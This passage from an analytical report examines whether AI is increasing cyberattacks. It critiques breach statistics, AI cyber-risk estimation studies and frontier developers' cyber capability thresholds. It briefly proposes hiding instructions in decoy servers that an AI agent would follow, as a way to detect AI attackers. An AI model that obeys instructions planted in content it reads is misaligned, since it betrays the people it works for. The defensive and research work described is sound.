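Defenders' use of AI makes the figures even harder to interpret. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June* (2026) reports that two versions of Chrome released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the 1,036 fixed in the previous 23 versions over two years. Attackers can no longer use those flaws as zero-days, so zero-days might have increased more without these fixes. But attackers can also study each published fix, which could increase N-days.

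Across all software, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Nobody knows how many of these flaws AI found, because the public catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws without listing them.

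### Attackers were getting faster before ChatGPT

If AI speeds up ordinary crime, it should also shorten time-to-exploit, the gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. Zafran's *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation* cites Mandiant's finding that the average fell from 63 days to less than zero in seven years. That period began several years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the trend. To show that AI contributed, researchers would need to find that the average fell faster once attackers had useful models.

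An average below zero means that attackers used some of the flaws before anyone disclosed them. Munera (2026) reports in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that this happened in 2025 with 29 percent of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its disclosure and three others five days after theirs. The average is about minus 11 days, although the attackers took five days to exploit each N-day. A rise in zero-days can therefore look like faster exploitation of N-days, so the average doesn't separate the two effects in dispute.

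Recent average delays can also look too short because slow attacks have not happened yet. If researchers collect their data at the end of September, the longest delay they can record for a flaw disclosed on 1 August is 60 days. An attack that first uses the flaw a year later will not be in the data. A fair comparison would give old and new flaws the same amount of time, for example by counting how many flaws in each group were used in attacks within 30 days of disclosure.

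There is nevertheless good evidence that some attacks now follow disclosure very quickly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that the gap between disclosure and widespread attacks shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In one case, attackers were using a new flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining programs within about 48 hours of its disclosure. In early 2026, one group used a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. A research company's AI agent had found that flaw, but this does not show that the attackers used AI.

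### What Verizon's 31 percent means

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent the previous year according to Munera. This was the most common way in for the first time. The 31 percent includes every breach that began this way, whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon's press release announced the result as vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", and the technology site Hackread then wrongly credited AI with the whole figure in its headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches" (Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*). ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* contains the same error.

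Verizon says the incidents also took place before November 2025, so the figures can't show any effect of the agent frameworks and stronger models of 2026. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), acknowledges that the data predates the latest models.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points to slow patching as the more likely cause. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32, and the typical organisation had 50 percent more critical flaws to patch. If organisations patch at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining flaws are gone after each median period, 62 percent of flaws would still be open after 30 days, up from 52 percent. With 50 percent more flaws to begin with, the typical organisation would have almost 80 percent more open flaws at that point. Attackers could then break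 in through unpatched flaws more often without becoming any faster.

Changes in which cases Verizon receives could also explain part of the rise. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that the number of confirmed breaches in Verizon's report nearly doubled, from 12,195 to more than 22,000. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, so the total may have grown only because they sent in more cases. Suppose Verizon received 12,000 breaches from its old sources, 20 percent of which began with a software flaw, and 10,000 from new sources, 44 percent of which did. The overall share would be 31 percent even if the share among the old sources had not changed.

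Figures on how attackers get in can vary widely between sources. Google Cloud found that attackers used flaws in other companies' software to get in in 44.5 percent of cases on its own platform in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9 percent in the first half. But software flaws were the way in for only 2 percent of the cases that Google's investigators handled across major cloud platforms and online services. Google suggests that its better default settings and login protection may have pushed attackers on its platform towards software flaws, an explanation that does not involve AI.

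### Ransoms, police complaints and insurance claims

Verizon found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent, but 69 percent of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was making each attack more profitable by late 2025.

Falls in the typical ransom and in the share of victims who pay do not rule out acceleration, because smaller payments can still add up to a larger total. Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies and 40 of them pay $150,000 each, so it earns $6 million. With AI, it attacks 200 smaller companies and 62 of them (31%) pay $100,000 each, so it earns $6.2 million. But better backups and more victims refusing to pay could produce the same falls without any change in the gang's methods.

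Average losses have a similar problem. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) gives an average cost per breach. If AI led criminals to attack many small firms, that average could fall while total losses rose.

Police complaints come closer to counting victims, including private individuals whom business surveys miss. But many victims never complain, and an easier reporting form can raise the number of complaints even when crime hasn't increased. Complaints could show that fraud is growing, though seldom why, because someone who pays a fake invoice can tell the police how much they lost but usually not whether a chatbot wrote the email.

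Insurers know how many customers could have made a claim, so they can calculate claims per thousand policies, whereas most other sources only count cases. But insurers may require customers to improve their security, so claims could fall while attacks on everyone else increase. Changes in what policies cover also affect the claim rate. A claim shows what an attack cost more reliably than how the attacker prepared it.

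### How CrowdStrike's 89 percent can mislead

CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure covers attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include attacks in which they did not use it.

Suppose 20 groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. In the first year, a security company knows that nine of them use AI, so it counts 900 attacks by AI-enabled groups. A year later it knows of 17 and counts 1,700, a rise of 89 percent, although the total number of attacks is still 2,000. Some of the eight additional groups may have used AI all along, and others may have used it only to translate an email. CrowdStrike may have counted more carefully than this, but its percentage alone does not show that AI caused any additional attacks.

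### What would a clean test need?

A better test would follow the same organisations for several years, with the same monitoring throughout, and record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Researchers would rate each organisation's defences in advance to tell whether attackers were reaching harder targets or just finding more easy ones. They would also need evidence of AI use that did not depend on AI companies detecting misuse by their own customers.

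Researchers would still have to estimate what would have happened without AI. One way is to compare attacks that AI helps with a lot and attacks that it hardly helps with. If the first kind rose by 60 percent and the second by 20 percent, the difference of 40 percentage points would be a rough estimate of AI's effect. This works only if both kinds would otherwise have grown at the same rate and attackers did not switch from one to the other. An unexpected outage at a major AI company might offer a cleaner comparison, since attacks that depend on its models should drop while others continue.

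Decoy servers would solve some of these problems because researchers can keep their defences unchanged. If attackers began breaking into the decoys sooner after vulnerabilities were disclosed than they used to, slower patching could not be the reason. Researchers could also hide instructions in the decoys that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore, which would help them recognise AI agents. Decoys are less useful for studying spies, who are unlikely to attack them.

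New capability would be harder to detect than acceleration even with perfect records, because breaches of hardened targets are rare. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the yearly breach rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If they study separate samples before and after the change, the number of organisations they need in each is roughly

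7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

If AI doubled the breach rate among ordinary companies from 5 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 companies in each sample to detect the increase. If it doubled the rate among hardened targets from 0.5 to 1 percent, they would need almost 4,700 in each. The lack of a visible rise in breaches of hardened targets is therefore weak evidence that AI has not made such breaches more common.

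## How can the added risk be estimated?

Attack statistics cannot yet show how much harm AI adds, so some researchers estimate it from its parts. The basic formula is a multiplication:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The added risk is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it. AI can change every factor that determines this loss. The number of attackers rises when beginners can carry out attacks that used to require training, and the number of attempts rises when an agent does work that used to take a person a week. A more convincing email or a newly found flaw improves the chance of success. The loss per success grows if AI picks out the most damaging files or gets the attacker into a larger company.

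Faster ordinary crime mostly raises the number of attempted attacks, while new capability raises the number of attackers who can carry out a given attack and the chance of success against targets that attackers previously could not compromise.

### Common crimes and rare disasters

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 2 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. Suppose AI then doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent.

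| | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | $80 million |
| Twice the attempts | 40,000 | 2% | 800 | $160 million |
| Higher success rate | 20,000 | 3% | 600 | $120 million |
| Both | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 | $240 million |

The two changes add $80 million and $40 million separately, but $160 million together, because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts. Testing each effect alone and adding the results would miss a quarter of the increase.

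Suppose AI also makes a rare disaster more likely, a single attack that costs $10 billion. If its yearly probability rises by 1.6 percentage points, from 1 to 2.6 percent, the expected yearly loss also grows by $160 million. A rise of only 0.5 points would add $50 million, and ordinary crime would be by far the bigger problem. The disaster would be the bigger problem if the rise were 5 points, which would add $500 million.

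Nobody can observe that probability. If the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and at 2.6 percent a year there is still a 77 percent chance. A decade without an attack would therefore do little to show which figure is right. Two people could agree about every reported intrusion and still disagree about which danger is greater.

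### Where does AI make attacks cheaper?

Studying attackers' costs is one way to avoid guessing the probabilities of rare events. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, and compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They chose the seven partly by analysing more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks.

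To find the expensive stages, researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI, and what that person would have to buy. The researchers valued the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that took at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources a bottleneck.

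| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing malware and exploits) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These shares show how much an attacker could save. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, the average attack would become 18 percent cheaper. If AI made installation free, the saving would be 3 percent.

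The researchers then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills needed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded at 40 percent of the tasks that involved hiding from defenders, but only 6 percent of those that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. That result dates from early 2025, and later models are so much better at building exploits that the same test would probably produce a different result today.

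The cost shares are also unreliable. The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 alone raises the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. The 13 attacks were also exceptional, so they are a poor guide to what the freight company's attackers would spend. An ordinary gang can buy its malware, which makes weaponisation much cheaper than it is for an expert who has to build everything.

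These costs are also not enough to use the loss formula, because the framework does not estimate how many more attacks a lower cost would lead to. If attacks become 18 percent cheaper, criminals might carry out a few more or twice as many. The framework also does not identify which stage limits the number of attacks. A stage that takes 36 percent of the budget is not necessarily the limiting one, and the attack chain leaves out laundering the ransom because it ends inside the victim's systems. A gang may spend very little on its only trustworthy launderer and still be unable to grow without a second one.

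### Putting numbers on nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate all four terms of the formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The study, led by the organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly loss without useful AI, mostly using data from before attackers widely used it. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they estimated the chance of completing each step and multiplied these together.

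Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied, the same percentage-point increase matters more at a hard step than at an easy one. Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of 90, 80, 50 and 10 percent, so the whole attack succeeds 3.6 percent of the time. If AI raises the first chance from 90 to 100 percent, the total rises to 4 percent, whereas raising the last from 10 to 20 percent doubles the total to 7.2 percent.

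The difficult part was converting an AI model's test scores into these numbers. Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. They then asked experts how many groups would attack, how often, and with what success if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task. No data link benchmark scores to the number of groups that would attack, so the experts' answers are informed guesses.

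The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because a single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated estimates in the roles of five invented experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

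According to these estimates, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. A model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase losses further. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the increases to work out each factor's share of the added risk. In the invented example above, attempts double and the success rate grows by half, so losses triple. The increase in attempts accounts for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63 percent, of the added losses, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37 percent.

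The result for attempts may count less than it seems to against the view that AI mainly speeds up crime, because more attackers also means more crime, and the simulated experts may have underestimated both attempts and attackers. In the scenario that people and Claude both assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. The study may therefore overstate the effect of better success rates and understate the effect of attack volume. The human experts also estimated a much larger total increase than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

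In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top states, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how the study calculated averages. For quantities, it used

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is estimated at 2, with a range of 1 to 20. The average is 4.8. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 2.5 but gives a range of only 1 to 5, the average falls to 2.7. The calculated risk goes down even though the expert expects more attacks, because the top of the range dropped from 20 to 5. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed the ranges in this way.

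The benchmarks are also weak because neither tests the ability to deceive people, although the largest increase was in phishing. The study assumes that attackers get round all safeguards and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a small check on the review process. The researchers falsified three estimates and warned the expert reviewer that some might be false. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments were closer to the original value than to the false one. This is mildly reassuring about the reviewer, but the original estimates could still be wrong.

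The method also works better for estimating acceleration than new capability. If 100 groups already carry out an attack, an expert can judge whether AI would make it 120 or 200. If amateurs never attack uranium plants, the starting number is zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the expert has to make up a figure without a baseline. The scenarios also omit attacks that nobody has thought of.

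### The risk of another NotPetya

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI would increase the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data. The paper, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers the kind of rare disaster that a study of ordinary attacks can easily miss.

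One estimate starts from two worms released in 2017, and puts the damage at about $1 billion for North Korea's WannaCry and about $10 billion for Russia's NotPetya. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, so the worms relied on an already known flaw (an "N-day") and on people who had not updated. Both could have been much worse. After seven hours, a researcher found an accidental "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from encrypting new systems, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine.

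Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no click from the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than ten million systems. They think such exploits, which include EternalBlue, are the main bottleneck for worms. The NSA reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, while the part of a worm that encrypts files costs about $1,000. In the best available list of major worms, the only two after 2008 came within three months of EternalBlue's leak.

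Their model divides attackers into five classes by skill. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to release such a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing. If *p*ᵢ is the result for class *i*, then

expected loss from the first worm = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅)] × damage.

The brackets contain the chance that at least one class attacks. If one class has a 5 percent chance, another has 20 percent and the rest have none, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 percent. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss is $2.4 billion.

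Halstead and Righetti then ask what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume that the AI has no safeguards and anyone can download it. According to the survey behind their risk model, there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people could gain an ability that is scarce even among states. Some would probably use it. Lone hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better email filters and faster updates made this much harder.

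In the model, such AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the overall risk directly.

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI that helps build elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
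| Chance of a $10 billion worm, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Yearly damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Yearly damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agree that the risk would at least roughly triple, but the dollar figures deserve little trust. Only 21 people answered the first round, eight of them experts, and some of those experts had commented on drafts of the study. Even the damage estimates that assume no AI progress are too high. Worms of this kind have caused about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find a baseline ten times higher implausible.

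Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in a year, although the study's own upper limit for one worm is about $150 billion. This adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss. Few people can say whether they believe the chance is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, but the choice changes the expected loss by billions of dollars.

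Evidence also suggests that elite exploits are not the only obstacle. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue, but the highly destructive worms that used it came from two states. Even North Korea's hackers made many mistakes in WannaCry's code. A lone hacker with an elite exploit might therefore fail to build the rest of the worm. But a model that could build such an exploit could probably help with the easier code too. The calculation also leaves out worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) explores with a laboratory prototype.

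AI would also help defenders, but probably more slowly, because it can speed up writing a fix but does less to get millions of owners to install it. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to be higher for two weeks to three months after the release of a much stronger model. After that the effect is unclear, partly because developers can use the same model to remove flaws before they ship new software.

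The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates too late, and cannot rule out that a freely downloadable model as strong as Mythos would already reach that level. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit meets most of the definition of an elite exploit, but probably far fewer than ten million machines were exposed to it, and the model's attempts on Linux, which is more widely used, failed.

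### Hackers or launderers?

All these estimates depend on what currently limits the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the limit is skilled labour. Many companies are vulnerable. Only 32 percent of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent use two-factor authentication. On this view, many vulnerable companies have escaped attack because there are too few trained criminals to target them all. If AI replaces some of that labour, attacks on these companies should increase sharply.

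Research on criminal markets suggests that the limit is instead cashing out, at least for ordinary profit-seeking crime. Suppose a gang can break into 5 companies a month and launder the proceeds from 10. If AI doubles its break-ins, its income doubles. A second gang can also launder the proceeds from 10, but it can already break into 20. If AI doubles its break-ins to 40, it can still collect from only 10. It may earn somewhat more by choosing the richest victims, but most of the extra break-ins bring in no money. The first gang would also gain little from a further doubling, because it would have reached the same limit.

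In the invented example at the start, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 400 to 1,200. If launderers could handle only 500 ransoms a year, the criminals would collect 500 payments. The other 700 victims might still lose money, because a company with encrypted servers cannot work even if nobody can launder its ransom. In the short run, a shortage of launderers therefore limits criminals' income more than victims' losses. Over time it should also reduce attacks, as gangs give up on break-ins that earn them nothing.

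There is some evidence on both sides of whether ransomware gangs are limited more by a shortage of skilled hackers or by the difficulty of collecting and laundering money. Murphy and Stone cite internal records from Conti, a large ransomware gang, that list vacancies requiring considerable knowledge and training. A gang that could not launder any more money would have had little reason to hire more hackers. But Conti was unusually well organised, and smaller gangs may have had more trouble getting paid. The bottleneck probably differs between groups, so a single multiplier for all criminals will overstate AI's effect on some and understate it on others.

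Launderers' fees could help show whether crime is limited more by labour or by the ability to turn break-ins into cash. If AI lets criminals carry out many more break-ins than they can cash out, launderers should be able to charge a larger share of the proceeds. If their share stays the same while the number of paid ransoms grows, labour was probably the tighter limit. Such prices are hard to find, as Thomas and colleagues discovered in 2015.

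A shortage of launderers does not limit attackers who do not want money, such as the makers of NotPetya. Their worm displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, since victims had no way to recover their files. The shortage is therefore a good reason to lower estimates of how much AI adds to ordinary extortion, but not estimates for destructive worms.

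## How have AI developers set their cyber thresholds?

AI developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone can reliably estimate the added risk. Several have therefore described in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Most of these descriptions cover both abilities that would speed up ordinary crime and abilities that would let attackers do something new.

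### OpenAI puts new capability above acceleration

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December 2023, had four levels for cyber (OpenAI, 2023). A model that made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time they needed for important tasks, was rated only Medium, and OpenAI could still release it. To reach High, a model had to develop exploits for hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan.

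On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels, which had played no part in the company's decisions, and redefined High as a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can meet this definition by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Critical, the level later at issue with Astra, kept almost the same wording as in 2023.

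Across all types of risk, OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector". It requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The two levels are close to the distinction between acceleration and new capability, but the High level for cyber includes both. For example, a small gang whose model finds zero-days has gained a new capability, and OpenAI counts that as High because it removes a limit on the number of attacks.

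OpenAI has not always described High in the same way. In December 2025, it described High as the ability to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. That description leaves out volume, so a model that removed some other bottleneck, such as slow ransom negotiations, might be High under the April wording but not under the December one. By February 2026, OpenAI was using the April wording again.

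In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The top one of its three cyber tiers repeats the definition of Critical. The middle tier repeats most of the definition of High but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This addition helps to clarify the baseline for High, because a model can reach the middle tier by giving a small group abilities that large and skilled teams already have.

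### What counts as "net new"?

The 2025 framework also has five criteria for deciding which risks OpenAI tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inspire the list.

The definition of "net new" can include faster versions of old crimes such as ransomware and phishing, although the name seems to rule them out. An outcome is net new if, without frontier AI, it could not be achieved "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" using tools and resources available in, for example, 2021. Cyber risk fits because AI can enable existing kinds of attack at a new scale. The harm that OpenAI associates with High is that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing attacks and increasing their number.

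Suppose that in 2021 one criminal with $10,000 could break into five companies a month. If a model lets the same criminal break into 500 a month for the same money, the outcome is net new, even though every break-in uses an old method. A gang of 100 people with $1 million could have done as much in 2021, but the comparison is with what the same attacker could have done on the same budget.

The criterion therefore excludes less than it appears to, because almost any large saving counts as net new if someone describes the attacker and the cost precisely enough. It does exclude anything the same attacker could already buy at a similar price. The British seller's $400 ransomware would probably not qualify, since criminals could already get ransomware in 2021.

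A baseline fixed in 2021 also stops the standard from slipping as AI spreads. If OpenAI compared each model with last year's, small improvements could add up to a very large one without any single model seeming to add much. The baseline determines which risks OpenAI tracks, but a separate clause lets it reduce its safeguards against them if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

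### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the EU

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose severe risks. The first version had two for cyber. One covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, where the risk is largely a greater volume of attacks. The other covered a model that let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure, which would be a new capability for that person.

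The second version, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted on 4 February 2025, included a level that a model would reach by making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. This is a demanding test. By the average cost shares that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated, the four most expensive stages make up 83 percent of an attack's cost, so a model that did all four for free would make the attack only about six times cheaper.

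In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced this level with one that applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new wording covers both sides of the dispute, because the added harm can come from more attacks, a higher chance that each succeeds, or greater damage from each. But applying it requires an estimate of total harm, which is much harder to produce than a list of tasks the model can do.

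Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The framework is still organised around capability levels, but the update added a new type, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some areas of risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties stronger safeguards to particular abilities. The October 2024 version listed cyber operations separately, as something the company was still investigating. The entry covered models that could greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days or running intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities, but no test result would automatically require stronger safeguards.

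Anthropic said that before setting a formal threshold, it needed to work out with outside experts how much models would help attackers and defenders. This is difficult to judge because the ability to find flaws helps both. A formal threshold could have forced Anthropic to restrict a model that was doing more good than harm. But without one, outsiders had no stated limit to hold the company to.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, names three cyber outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. The first is an automated attack that gets all the way through a corporate network protected to a high standard. The second is automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams that involve long conversations with victims, such as romance scams.

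This third outcome is the clearest case of acceleration in any of the frameworks. Nobody needs AI to run a romance scam, but a human scammer has to spend weeks talking to each victim and can talk to only a few at once. A model that held the conversations by itself would remove that limit. Meta runs social networks where scammers look for victims, which may be why it thought of fraud when the other developers did not. But Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for models that would uniquely make one of its harmful scenarios possible. If scammers could get the same result with another company's model, Meta's model might not meet that condition.

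The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Its definition, which OpenAI repeats almost word for word, covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that AI enables by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or by significantly increasing their impact. Its examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically and "attack scaling". Under the Code, each developer defines its own tiers, with no single cyber level set for every company. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template to help companies do this. The template is based mainly on the Code and includes a section for estimating when models will reach the next tier.

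The table sorts the main clauses by what they target.

| Framework and level | What the model must do | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium, 2023 | Make skilled attackers much faster | Cost |
| OpenAI, High, 2023 | Exploit hardened targets unaided, or carry out a detailed plan | Finding flaws unaided, automation |
| OpenAI, High, 2025 | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Limits on scale |
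| OpenAI, Critical, 2023 and 2025 | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or devise and run novel attacks on hardened targets | Zero-days unaided, automation against hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy, 2024 | Automate attacks on poorly defended organisations | Limits on scale |
| Google DeepMind, enablement, 2024 | Let an amateur carry out severe attacks | Capability new to the attacker |
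| Google DeepMind, uplift, February 2025 | Make high-impact attacks ten times cheaper | Cost |
| Google DeepMind, uplift, September 2025 | Add expected harm on a severe scale | Any of these |
| Anthropic, 2024, no formal threshold | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Automation, zero-days |
| Meta, first outcome, 2025 | Break into a well-protected company network | Automation against hardened targets |
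| Meta, second outcome, 2025 | Find and exploit critical zero-days | Zero-days unaided |
| Meta, third outcome, 2025 | Run long scams on a large scale | Limits on scale |
| EU Code, 2025, no fixed level | Lower barriers to entry or increase impact | Any of these |

### Which model did OpenAI first treat as High?

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, show whether it judged each model to have reached High. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), dated 18 December, reports the same judgement for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was stronger but not consistent enough. News reports such as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), published on 10 December, can give the impression that OpenAI reached High that year. OpenAI had announced only that it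 was planning as though each new model could reach High.

The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, reports no definitive evidence that the model reached High. OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

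OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It set a warning level on one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

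The tests also match the definition only loosely. On the test for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 87 percent, a gap of about three attempts in 102. The gap was much wider on the simulated networks, where the newer model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one 8. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so one that succeeded only 10 percent of the time would have an 81 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This scoring is a sensible way to check whether a model can ever complete a scenario, but it is a poor measure of whether an attacker could rely on the model.

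### Astra crosses the second line

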